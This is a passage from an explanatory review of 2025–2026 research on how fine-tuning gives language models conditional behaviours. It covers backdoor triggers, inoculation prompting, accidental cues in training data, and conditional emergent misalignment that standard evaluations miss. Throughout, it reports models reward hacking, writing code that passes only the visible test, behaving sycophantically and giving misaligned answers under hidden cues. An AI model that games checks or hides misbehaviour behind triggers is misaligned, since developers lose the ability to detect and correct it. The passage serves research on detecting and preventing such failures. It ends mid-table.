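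This doesn't establish that the model detects each half of the condition and then combines them, because its training data included near misses. Training on those prompts could have changed how the model processes them, even if the change plays no part in the triggered behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity to a trigger in control models that had seen it only with normal replies.

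A further experiment gives the idea some support. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for changing its activations on the near misses. Even with the mildest penalty they tried, the behaviour appeared on only 43% of the correct prompts, down from 100%, and now on 6% of the wrong ones. Learning the exact condition may therefore require the model to process near misses differently, though the penalty could also have made training harder in general. The researchers tried the penalty on only this trigger.

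### What decides the outcome

The training examples limit which part of a trigger a model can learn, because they determine which conditions it can tell apart during training. Within those limits, the part it learns depends on both the model and the trigger. When trained on the same data, Qwen relied on "RFC" and Llama on "per". The same Qwen model reduced one trigger to a reference to an RFC, but seems to have learned another as a phrase.

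Lelle suggests that the models may differ because their tokenizers divide the trigger differently, because they favour rare or common tokens to different degrees, or because one gives more weight to the first token and the other to the token with the most content. Rarity alone can't determine which part a model learns, since "per" is one of the most ordinary words in the trigger. But "per" is also the first word, and few user prompts begin with it.

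Chance seems less important in this case. All three Llama runs favoured prefixes that begin with "per", including the run in which the full trigger worked only 30% of the time. This suggests that the preference is a stable property of the model, which researchers might eventually learn to predict. Lelle says that the mechanism is not understood and that defenders can't predict from a trigger and a base model which token the model will learn to respond to. A developer therefore has to test the trained model on the trigger's separate tokens, on versions with one word missing or replaced, and on the trigger in other positions, and repeat the tests if the base model changes.

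## Why does wanted behaviour sometimes appear only under its training prompt?

A model can learn too narrow a condition, so that a behaviour the developer wants everywhere appears only under the training prompt. If every fine-tuning example has the same system prompt, the model can fit the data equally well by always showing the new behaviour or by showing it only after that prompt. Testing with the same prompt won't show which of these the model learned, and the behaviour may weaken once customers write their own prompts.

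Much of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a method for suppressing unwanted behaviour. It often works, but it can also suppress wanted behaviour, partly because both become conditional on the training prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

Models often learn something unwanted along with something useful from the same training data. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves the replies unchanged. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the request, and the model shows much less of the unwanted behaviour than it would after ordinary training.

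Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simple example (this is a different team from the one behind the "Sure" experiment). They rewrote the answers to school maths questions so that every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers and tested it on general chat prompts:

| Instruction during training | Language in the test | Capital letters in the test |
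|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish | Almost never |

The method also worked when half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the model later replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to reply in French.

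A training prompt can reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. The models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report similar results in four other settings. In one, they trained a Qwen 2 model on code that passed the visible test but did not solve the problem. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat of this kind. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, worked much worse.

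Both teams studied only supervised fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes cite later work on reinforcement learning, in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task).

### A prompt that describes an unknown trigger

Inoculation can also disable a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 insecure code examples with a trigger in the user's message and 6,000 secure ones without it. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, the model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and normal ones otherwise. The researchers then repeated the training with five different system prompts and tested the trigger without them:

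| Content of the training prompt | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| The model is evil, but only when the exact trigger appears | Greatly weakened |
| The model is evil, but only when an unusual token appears | Greatly weakened |
| The model has an unusual behaviour, but only when an unusual token appears | Greatly weakened |
| The model is evil | Much less effect |
| The model is being fine-tuned to have an unusual behaviour | Much less effect |

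The second and third prompts don't require knowing the trigger or which examples contain it. They probably work because they fit both halves of the data. A prompt that only describes the model as evil leads it to predict bad code in every example, which is wrong for the 6,000 secure ones.

A developer would still have to suspect a backdoor of roughly this kind. The test shows only that the trigger stopped working under ordinary system prompts. The model may still have learned the backdoor, but in a form that needs both the trigger and the inoculation prompt.

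### When an irrelevant prompt works too

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that inoculation prompting suppresses an unwanted trait partly because the training prompt differs from the prompt in use, whatever the instruction is about. They call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is much stronger with the pattern than under diverse prompts that lack it. Conditionalization can affect everything the data teaches, including wanted behaviour, whereas ideal inoculation would suppress only the trait that the instruction requests.

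The researchers tested this in seven setups based on the two original papers, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress. They trained models with ordinary prompts, fixed inoculation prompts, many rephrasings of those prompts, and irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus or a statement that the model is a perfume designer. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

| Setup | Trait to keep | Trait to suppress | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation prompts suppress both traits | Rephrasing restores the trait to keep |
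|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles | For example, French | For example, playfulness | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | Either one | The other | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Medical advice | Bad medical advice | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Insecure code | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking in chat | Reward hacking | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
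| Python problems | Code that passes only the given test | Broad misalignment | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Reddit arguments | Persuasiveness | Toxicity | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In these setups, the trait to keep is whatever the data teaches directly, even when it is something nobody wants, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The trait to suppress is a side effect of learning it.

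In the first setup, a single fixed inoculation prompt almost eliminated the wanted trait in two of the pairs, French with capitals and poetic with sceptical. Using many rephrasings of the prompt brought the wanted trait back while the unwanted one stayed low, which was the best outcome in the study. Elsewhere, rephrasing usually brought back both traits. It removed all protection against broad misalignment with insecure code and left only slight protection with medical advice. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which proposes stratified inoculation, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describe later attempts to keep the wanted trait by other means.

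The effect of irrelevant prompts did not appear in every setup. In the Spanish and capitals setup, these prompts made both traits carry over more strongly to new questions, for reasons that remain unclear. With medical advice, one persona prompt reduced broad misalignment without reducing the bad advice. The Python setup never produced measurable misalignment, so there was nothing to suppress. In extra versions of the medical and Reddit setups, where the model also had to learn to cite sources, inoculation did not reduce this wanted trait. Riché and Warncke suspect that misalignment and toxicity discourage citing sources, and that suppressing them therefore helps. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

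Even switching from one bland system prompt to another could weaken a trait. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" were noticeably less misaligned than models trained and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" throughout. Varying the wording of the system prompt doesn't fully solve this. If every training example has a system prompt, the behaviour can come to depend on the role tags around the prompt, and so may weaken in a test without a system prompt.

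A simpler flaw in some inoculation prompts is that they request exactly what the training data contains, such as harmful medical advice. If the model already obeys the prompt, it learns almost nothing from training, wanted or unwanted. Riché and Warncke identify such a prompt in four of the setups and warn that its results can look like successful inoculation.

They conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of the reported effect, but that most of the effect is genuine where inoculation works well. They couldn't determine how large each part is, and the sizes seem to vary greatly between setups. They recommend that future experiments include irrelevant prompts as a comparison and use a test prompt that differs equally from the training prompts of all the models being compared.

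### A formula with both effects

A simple mathematical model by Wichers and colleagues helps to separate inoculation from conditionalization, although they developed it before this criticism. Let *b* be the level of a trait in the original model without the training prompt, *s* its level in the original model with that prompt, and *d* its level in the training data. If training succeeds completely, the trait under the training prompt goes from *s* to *d*. A share *k* of that change carries over to use without the prompt, so the final level there is

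$$b + k\,(d - s)$$

Inoculation works by raising *s*, which leaves less for training to change. Conditionalization means that *k* is below 1, which reduces the effect of training on every trait.

In an invented example, two traits start at 0 and the training data shows both at 100. Training and testing with the same neutral prompt gives *k* = 1, so both traits reach 100. Training with an irrelevant prompt that has *k* = 0.6 brings both to only 60 at test. An inoculation prompt with the same *k* also brings the wanted trait to 60. But that prompt already raises the unwanted trait to 80 before training, so training adds only 20, and the trait reaches 0.6 × 20 = 12 at test. If rephrasing the inoculation prompt raised *k* to 1, the wanted trait would return to 100 and the unwanted one would rise only to 20.

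Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies with two chosen styles and rated eight traits to estimate *k*, which was usually close to 1. Riché and Warncke found strong conditionalization in a similar setup, but they used a different model and about six times as many training examples. They also found that irrelevant prompts had a stronger suppressive effect in this setup as the dataset grew.

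The formula also explains why inoculating against one trait can keep a model from learning a wanted trait that often accompanies it. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated against playfulness, the model also failed to learn the empathy they wanted. Playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the instruction raised *s* for both traits. Inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact, since brief replies aren't especially playful.

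However, the formula can't easily explain why rephrasing sometimes restores the unwanted trait completely. In the invented case, the formula allows the trait to rise only to 20 if the rephrased prompts elicit it as strongly as the original. Part of the protection must therefore develop during training. Riché and Warncke suggest that the model quickly learns to show the unwanted trait after the fixed prompt, and that training then puts little pressure on it to learn the trait more generally. Using thousands of different wordings might slow that initial learning.

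### Less surprise, a learned condition or a new interpretation

There are three main explanations of why inoculation works. They overlap, and the evidence suggests that more than one is partly right.

Tan and colleagues favour an explanation based on surprise. The instruction makes the unwanted replies more probable before training starts, so the weights have to change less. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures this as

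$$A = \ln\frac{P_{\text{with}}(y)}{P_{\text{without}}(y)}$$

where *P*<sub>with</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives to a reply *y* when the prompt contains the instruction, and *P*<sub>without</sub>(*y*) is the probability when it doesn't. Suppose training is to raise a reply's probability to 0.9. From 0.01, the natural logarithm has to rise by 4.50. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.5, then *A* is 3.91 and training has to add only 0.59.

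An experiment with two invented personas supports this. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish with one of these prompts. Once the prompt was removed, "You are Bob" had suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it, while "You are Alice" had suppressed capitals less strongly. Neither prompt mentions language or capitals, so the effect must come from what the model had learned to associate with each name.

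Measurements of the loss also suggest this explanation. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on replies written in an "evil" persona. Before training, prompts requesting evil replies lowered the average loss on this data from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. In the main tests, models trained with random sentences and neutral instructions were 97% and 95% as evil, respectively, as one trained without them.

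Wichers and colleagues also found that the instructions that most strongly elicited a behaviour before training usually suppressed it best after training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, a base model without instruction tuning, the prompts elicited no reward hacking before training, yet some still suppressed it well. How surprising the behaviour was before training can't fully explain this result, but the model may have learned to follow the prompt early in training.

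The second explanation is that the model learns the unwanted behaviour in full and ties it to the prompt. The effect of irrelevant prompts and the advantage of a single fixed prompt both support this. Grant and colleagues trained models on sycophantic replies, which flatter users or agree with their mistakes. Without inoculation, the models scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy. Drawing each example's instruction at random from three prompts lowered this to 41.1, and using one prompt throughout lowered it to 5.6 on average. In their experiments on evil replies in capital letters, using a single prompt also blocked most of the harmless capitals. The results for random and neutral prompts seem to contradict this explanation, but those tests used the same system prompt as training. When the researchers changed it, several irrelevant prompts also gave some protection, and most of the evil behaviour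 that remained after inoculation disappeared.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated misbehaviour can return under prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. But that prompt describes the model as malicious, so a model without this training might also misbehave under it. The 48.1% figure therefore doesn't by itself measure what the models learned in training.

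Kwon and colleagues tried many system prompts and compared the model's activations just before each reply with its activations on the training examples. The more similar the activations were, the more misaligned the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in a 14B model. Similarity of wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, gave weaker correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. For capital letters, similar activations predicted the behaviour very well, while similar text did not predict it at all. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the behaviour depends more on the state a prompt produces in the model than on the prompt's words.

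The third explanation is that the instruction changes how the model interprets the situation. Insecure code that nobody requested looks malicious, but if the prompt already describes the assistant as malicious, the model has no reason to infer from the code how it should behave elsewhere. Earlier research found that training on insecure code causes less broad misalignment when the user wants the code for teaching, which Tan and colleagues consider a form of inoculation.

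Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from a sycophancy experiment by Wichers and colleagues. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model praises the user and agrees. The user was always right in training, but the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Most training prompts stating that the user's solution was correct reduced this, as did telling the model to behave as if it were correct. Telling the model to *say* that the user was correct worked poorly, even though it calls for the same reply. Changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. These differences would be surprising if only the probability of the reply mattered, but nobody checked whether the prompts made the training replies equally probable.

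Interpretation can't explain every case, because replying in Spanish or in capital letters needs no justification. It is also hard to test separately, because a prompt that makes a reply appropriate usually makes it more probable too. A better test would compare prompts that lower the loss equally but give the model different reasons for the reply.

### Suppression without correction

Suppressing an unwanted behaviour doesn't ensure that the right one takes its place. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a version of the divisor task rebuilt so that models could not solve it by shortcuts. When the user proposes a wrong answer, a good reply has to reject it and give the correct one. The researchers tried 16 inoculation prompts before and after the user's message, with four random seeds each.

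Prompts placed after the user's message worked best by the usual measure, lowering agreement with wrong users by 20.9 percentage points on average and by 55.3 in the best case. But the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of replies in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided committing to an answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong number or reasoning. Such replies appeared whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points.

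Wichers and colleagues counted how often the model agreed with wrong users and how often it solved problems when the user proposed no solution. Neither measure tests whether a model corrects a mistaken user. Their training data couldn't have taught the model to do so, because the user in it was never wrong. An inoculation prompt can stop a model from learning part of what its data demonstrates, but a behaviour the data never demonstrates has to come from the original model or from new examples.

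## How do incidental features of the training data become triggers?

Any feature of the training data that predicts which behaviour is right can become a trigger, even if nobody intended it. Developers combine datasets that differ in wording and format, so a model may show a skill whenever a prompt resembles the data that taught it. The worst result is usually an odd answer, but if some of the data teaches bad behaviour, a harmless-looking cue may cause serious misbehaviour.

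### Wording and layout

Murray and colleagues traced several accidental triggers to their source in Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 whose training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested, probably because much of its coding data is unusually formal. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

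A maths dataset did more damage. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. 65% of its answers use a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may make up the package's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50% more and its accuracy fell. They also gave logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which call for very short answers. The model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed.

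Tülu 3's training data includes about 250 questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with replies that deny the claim. Tülu 3 also denied true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test whether the data caused this, the researchers trained new models on altered versions of it. Models trained on fewer of these examples denied true claims less often. Leaving out the larger dataset that the examples came from, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, also reduced the error. A trigger's strength can therefore depend partly on data that doesn't contain the trigger.

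For models with secret training data, Murray and colleagues built an automated search called SURF. It starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "uses formal vocabulary". One model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, and another scores the target model's replies from 0 to 100 for how clearly they show the failure. In the next round, the search picks each attribute *a* with a probability proportional to

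$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where *j* runs over the highest-scoring prompts so far, *s<sub>j</sub>* is a prompt's score, and the last factor is 1 if *a* was among its attributes *A<sub>j</sub>* and 0 otherwise. The search thus concentrates on attributes that keep appearing in successful prompts.

One failure that Murray and colleagues studied was in Claude Haiku 4.5, which denies that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gives 13 as the correct answer. They tried many wordings of a similar sum, 20 times each. The model answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?". They found no clear rule behind the differences, and without the training data they couldn't confirm the cause.

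Making a model larger or training it further doesn't reliably remove such triggers. The Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all had them. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Training a language model on something as narrow as insecure code can lead to broad misbehaviour, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues studied conditional misalignment, in which the misbehaviour appears only when a prompt contains cues resembling the training data.

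Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one who was choosing guests for a seafood dinner party. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these three questions.

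The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mix, but its appendix shows some from GPT-4.1 even with 10% poisonous recipes.

Dubiński and colleagues then mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. They tested the models on the eight questions, without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

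| Insecure code in the training data | System prompt in the test | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Coding prompt | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding prompt | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Every mix up to 90% | None | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |

Even 10% chat data made the models look almost normal without the cue. By comparison, in the original research, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks. The chat data seems to have taught the models where to behave well more than it taught them to stop misbehaving, since GPT-4o with the coding prompt was nearly as misaligned at a 20% mix as at a 90% mix.

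Cues other than that system prompt also worked. Misalignment rose when the question was part of a web-application template or came with a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When its training data contained bad security advice instead of insecure code, a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner worked as a cue.

Benign training afterwards removed much more of the effect. The researchers first trained models only on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 chat examples. After all 10,000, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about 0.1% without it. The researchers emphasise that the cue still works, but 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also remained more misaligned with the cue than without it, and DeepSeek did so even after about 43,000 chat examples.

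### Why the behaviour becomes conditional

When all the training data concerns one topic, a model doesn't always make the new behaviour conditional on that topic. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that gave outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying the United States had 38 states. It could have fitted the data equally well by using old names only when asked about birds.

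They suggest an explanation in terms of Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *D* is the training data and *h* is a possible way for the model to behave. *D* is equally probable whether the model always speaks from the 19th century or does so only when asked about birds, so which behaviour is more likely depends on the prior *P*(*h*). The prior favours always speaking this way, because pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers but probably none who speak like one only when asked to name a bird.

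The same reasoning could explain why chat data makes misalignment conditional. Suppose a model that always misbehaves is half as likely to produce a given ordinary chat reply as one that misbehaves only in coding contexts. After 100 such replies, the odds that the model always misbehaves, rather than only in coding contexts, fall by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, which would outweigh almost any prior.

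A model can learn to misbehave only when a trigger is present, even if its training data contains no benign examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt told the model to put its reply between a start tag and an end tag. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of general questions with this instruction and 0.0–1.0% without it. One possible reason is that the original models already behaved well without the instruction, and the training never included a prompt without it. If so, this is the same conditionalization that can confine wanted behaviour to the prompt used in training.

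The separation was weaker for risky financial advice, where models gave misaligned answers 6–16% of the time without the instruction and 21–40% with it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas overlap more with general knowledge and are therefore harder to isolate.

He also argues that these triggers differ from ordinary backdoors because they still work when reworded. In one model, two paraphrases of the tag instruction produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the original. But both paraphrases mentioned the same tags. In another test, where the model had to begin its reply with a phrase about a duck, every variation kept the word "duck". The models may therefore have responded to particular words rather than to the meaning of the instruction. Deliberately planted triggers can also work when reworded, so this doesn't distinguish them from accidental ones.

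### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Inoculation prompting can also create a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". As in earlier tests, inoculation worked well without a system prompt, but the models gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, such as one describing the assistant as truth-seeking. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did this.

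A cue that resembles the training prompt in form can trigger the behaviour even when it means the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The models had seemed harmless in ordinary tests, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions were framed as class material, even though the prompt stated that the answer would *not* intentionally contain errors. GPT-4o was barely affected, at 0.3%.

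Dubiński and colleagues found stronger effects with a dataset from the work on weird generalization. It contains 90 harmless answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions request the same unusual answer format. When asked their name in this format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This largely or completely suppressed the Hitler answer in nine of them when there was no system prompt.

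When the researchers restored the training prompt, those nine models answered "Hitler" nearly 100% of the time. Models trained without inoculation never did so under that prompt, which shows that inoculation had made it a trigger. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the answer back at substantial rates. The evidence is weaker for another prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", because it also raised the rate in models without inoculation, from 31% to 69%, and its effect on the inoculated models ranged from 0% to 90%.

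A different inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, produced a much narrower condition. Restoring the prompt brought back the Hitler answer about 90% of the time, as did some close paraphrases, but removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" prevented it. Nobody has explained why the two prompts generalised so differently.

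Similarity inside the model may help to explain why related prompts work. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far a test prompt *x* was from the harmful training data:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

where *h*(*x*) is the original model's activation at the last token of the prompt and μ is the average activation for the training prompts. They sorted 822 prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average scores for harmful answers after fine-tuning. Closer groups scored higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The relation for single prompts may be weaker, because averaging over groups hides much of the variation.

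Distance can't explain all of the changes in a model's answers. Adding a random token or two to a question often changed the answers greatly, and Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between those changes and distance. Layout also had a large effect. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average.

### Replies the model wrote itself

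Dubiński and colleagues expected on-policy data to produce weaker triggers. The model itself generates these replies under the inoculation prompt, so they are already probable before training. In the main test, models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. On-policy training alone would have changed almost nothing, so the researchers removed some replies by an arbitrary rule, such as rejecting any that contained a word beginning with "a".

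The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight general questions when the inoculation prompt was present. In the last row, the test prompt was similar but not identical to the training prompts.

| Model | Training data | Replies from another model | Model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong trivia answers, longer inoculation prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
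| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers, longer inoculation prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers, stricter filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

On-policy data helped in most of these cases, but Qwen3-32B's results depended on which replies the filter removed. The researchers also ranked replies from five models by their probability under the model they were about to train. Inoculated DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable replies. The rate rose to 8.7% for the fourth rank and was 7.4% for the least probable replies. The results may therefore depend on how much the replies differ from the trained model's usual output, rather than on which model wrote them.

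Training on reasoning as well as answers also helped. Dubiński and colleagues report a fall from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1, but the 18.4% came from replies of at most eight words, while those in the reasoning experiment had at least twenty. A fairer comparison, using the same answers, gave 3.1% with their reasoning and 6.3% without it.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

A trigger doesn't have to be in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues call it an inductive backdoor when a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator in the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Neither that year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned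 about the films before fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, the model learned to act as various US presidents in response to strings of digits, each containing the president's number in a fixed position. In some training runs, the model also responded correctly to the strings for presidents left out of training. In those runs, accuracy on the new strings jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no comparable change, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the jump.

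### Why standard evaluations miss these conditions

An evaluation can detect a triggered behaviour only if some of its prompts contain the trigger. If a share *q* of the prompts contains it, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

$$r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the rate with the trigger and *r*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. For example, if one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, *r*<sub>1</sub> is 22% and *r*<sub>0</sub> is zero, the overall rate is 0.022%, or about two answers in 10,000. Asking the same eight questions many more times wouldn't help if none of them contained the trigger.

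Results on general tests can be equally reassuring. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes was as accurate as the original on questions unrelated to fish from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Developers who know which data is bad can add its typical features to their tests, but they often don't know. SURF can search for cues without access to the training data, but it needs a description of the failure. It may also miss cues unlike anything in Tülu 3's data, because Murray and colleagues took its list of attributes from that data. Testing only without a system prompt can make a model look worse or better than it is in use. Claude's published system prompts made the failures that SURF found much rarer, whereas harmless system prompts brought out misbehaviour in the inoculated models.

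Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to create 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour outside their subject. In tests on 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers were asked to pick out a behaviour that the data caused. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier model. The searches favoured surprising datasets, so side effects may be easier to predict in ordinary data. But a side effect that appeared only after a particular cue could be even harder to predict than these general ones.

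### From small experiments to production models

Small fine-tuning experiments show that a model can learn an accidental condition, but the percentages they report are a poor guide to production models. Most of the misalignment studies above used supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, tested the model on eight questions, and had another model judge the answers. When Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings of 200 answers, the correlation was only about 0.6.

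Minor features of the data, such as answer length, can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent quick recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Uncontrolled differences in length could affect other experiments that compare benign and harmful data.

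Ye and colleagues cite a case from a production model. Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and left that training out of Opus 4.8. This shows that ordinary-looking data can have serious side effects at full scale, but it doesn't show that the dishonesty depended on a cue.

The closest evidence for conditional misalignment comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss. Models trained in a realistic reinforcement learning setup learned to exploit flaws in their scoring and became broadly misaligned. Later safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75–90% on tests that didn't include the inoculation prompt, so these results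 don't show whether the prompt had become a trigger.

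## Which training data makes the condition more exact?

A learned condition becomes more exact when the training data includes contrastive examples, which differ in the trigger and in the correct behaviour but in little else. Ordinary inoculation prompting includes none, because every training prompt requests the unwanted behaviour. This helps explain why inoculated models can lose wanted behaviour, and why prompts that merely resemble the request can set off misbehaviour. In 2026, researchers found that a few hundred contrastive examples greatly reduce both problems. But these examples don't stop users from setting off the behaviour deliberately. The most successful way to prevent that was to use a trigger that users can't type.

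### Stratified inoculation

*Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes stratified inoculation for datasets in which most examples teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. Discarding these mixed examples would leave little to train on, so the developer keeps them and picks out a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait. The mixed examples get the inoculation prompt, while the clean ones get varied system prompts that don't request the unwanted trait.

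In the main experiments, each training run had about 5,000 places for examples. The 250 clean examples made up 5% of that number, but each appeared five times, so together they filled 25% of the places. Their system prompts came in equal parts from four groups:

- general prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant"
- irrelevant statements, such as one about how long honey keeps
- requests for the opposite behaviour, such as careful financial guidance
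- an instruction to reject the inoculation prompt, which it quotes in full

The last group is the most demanding, because these prompts contain every word of the trigger and still call for normal behaviour.

The researchers tested the method in six setups. The table gives the average score for the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under new prompts that did not request it. The last column is for models trained on 20 times as many different clean examples and no mixed ones.

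| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Plain inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
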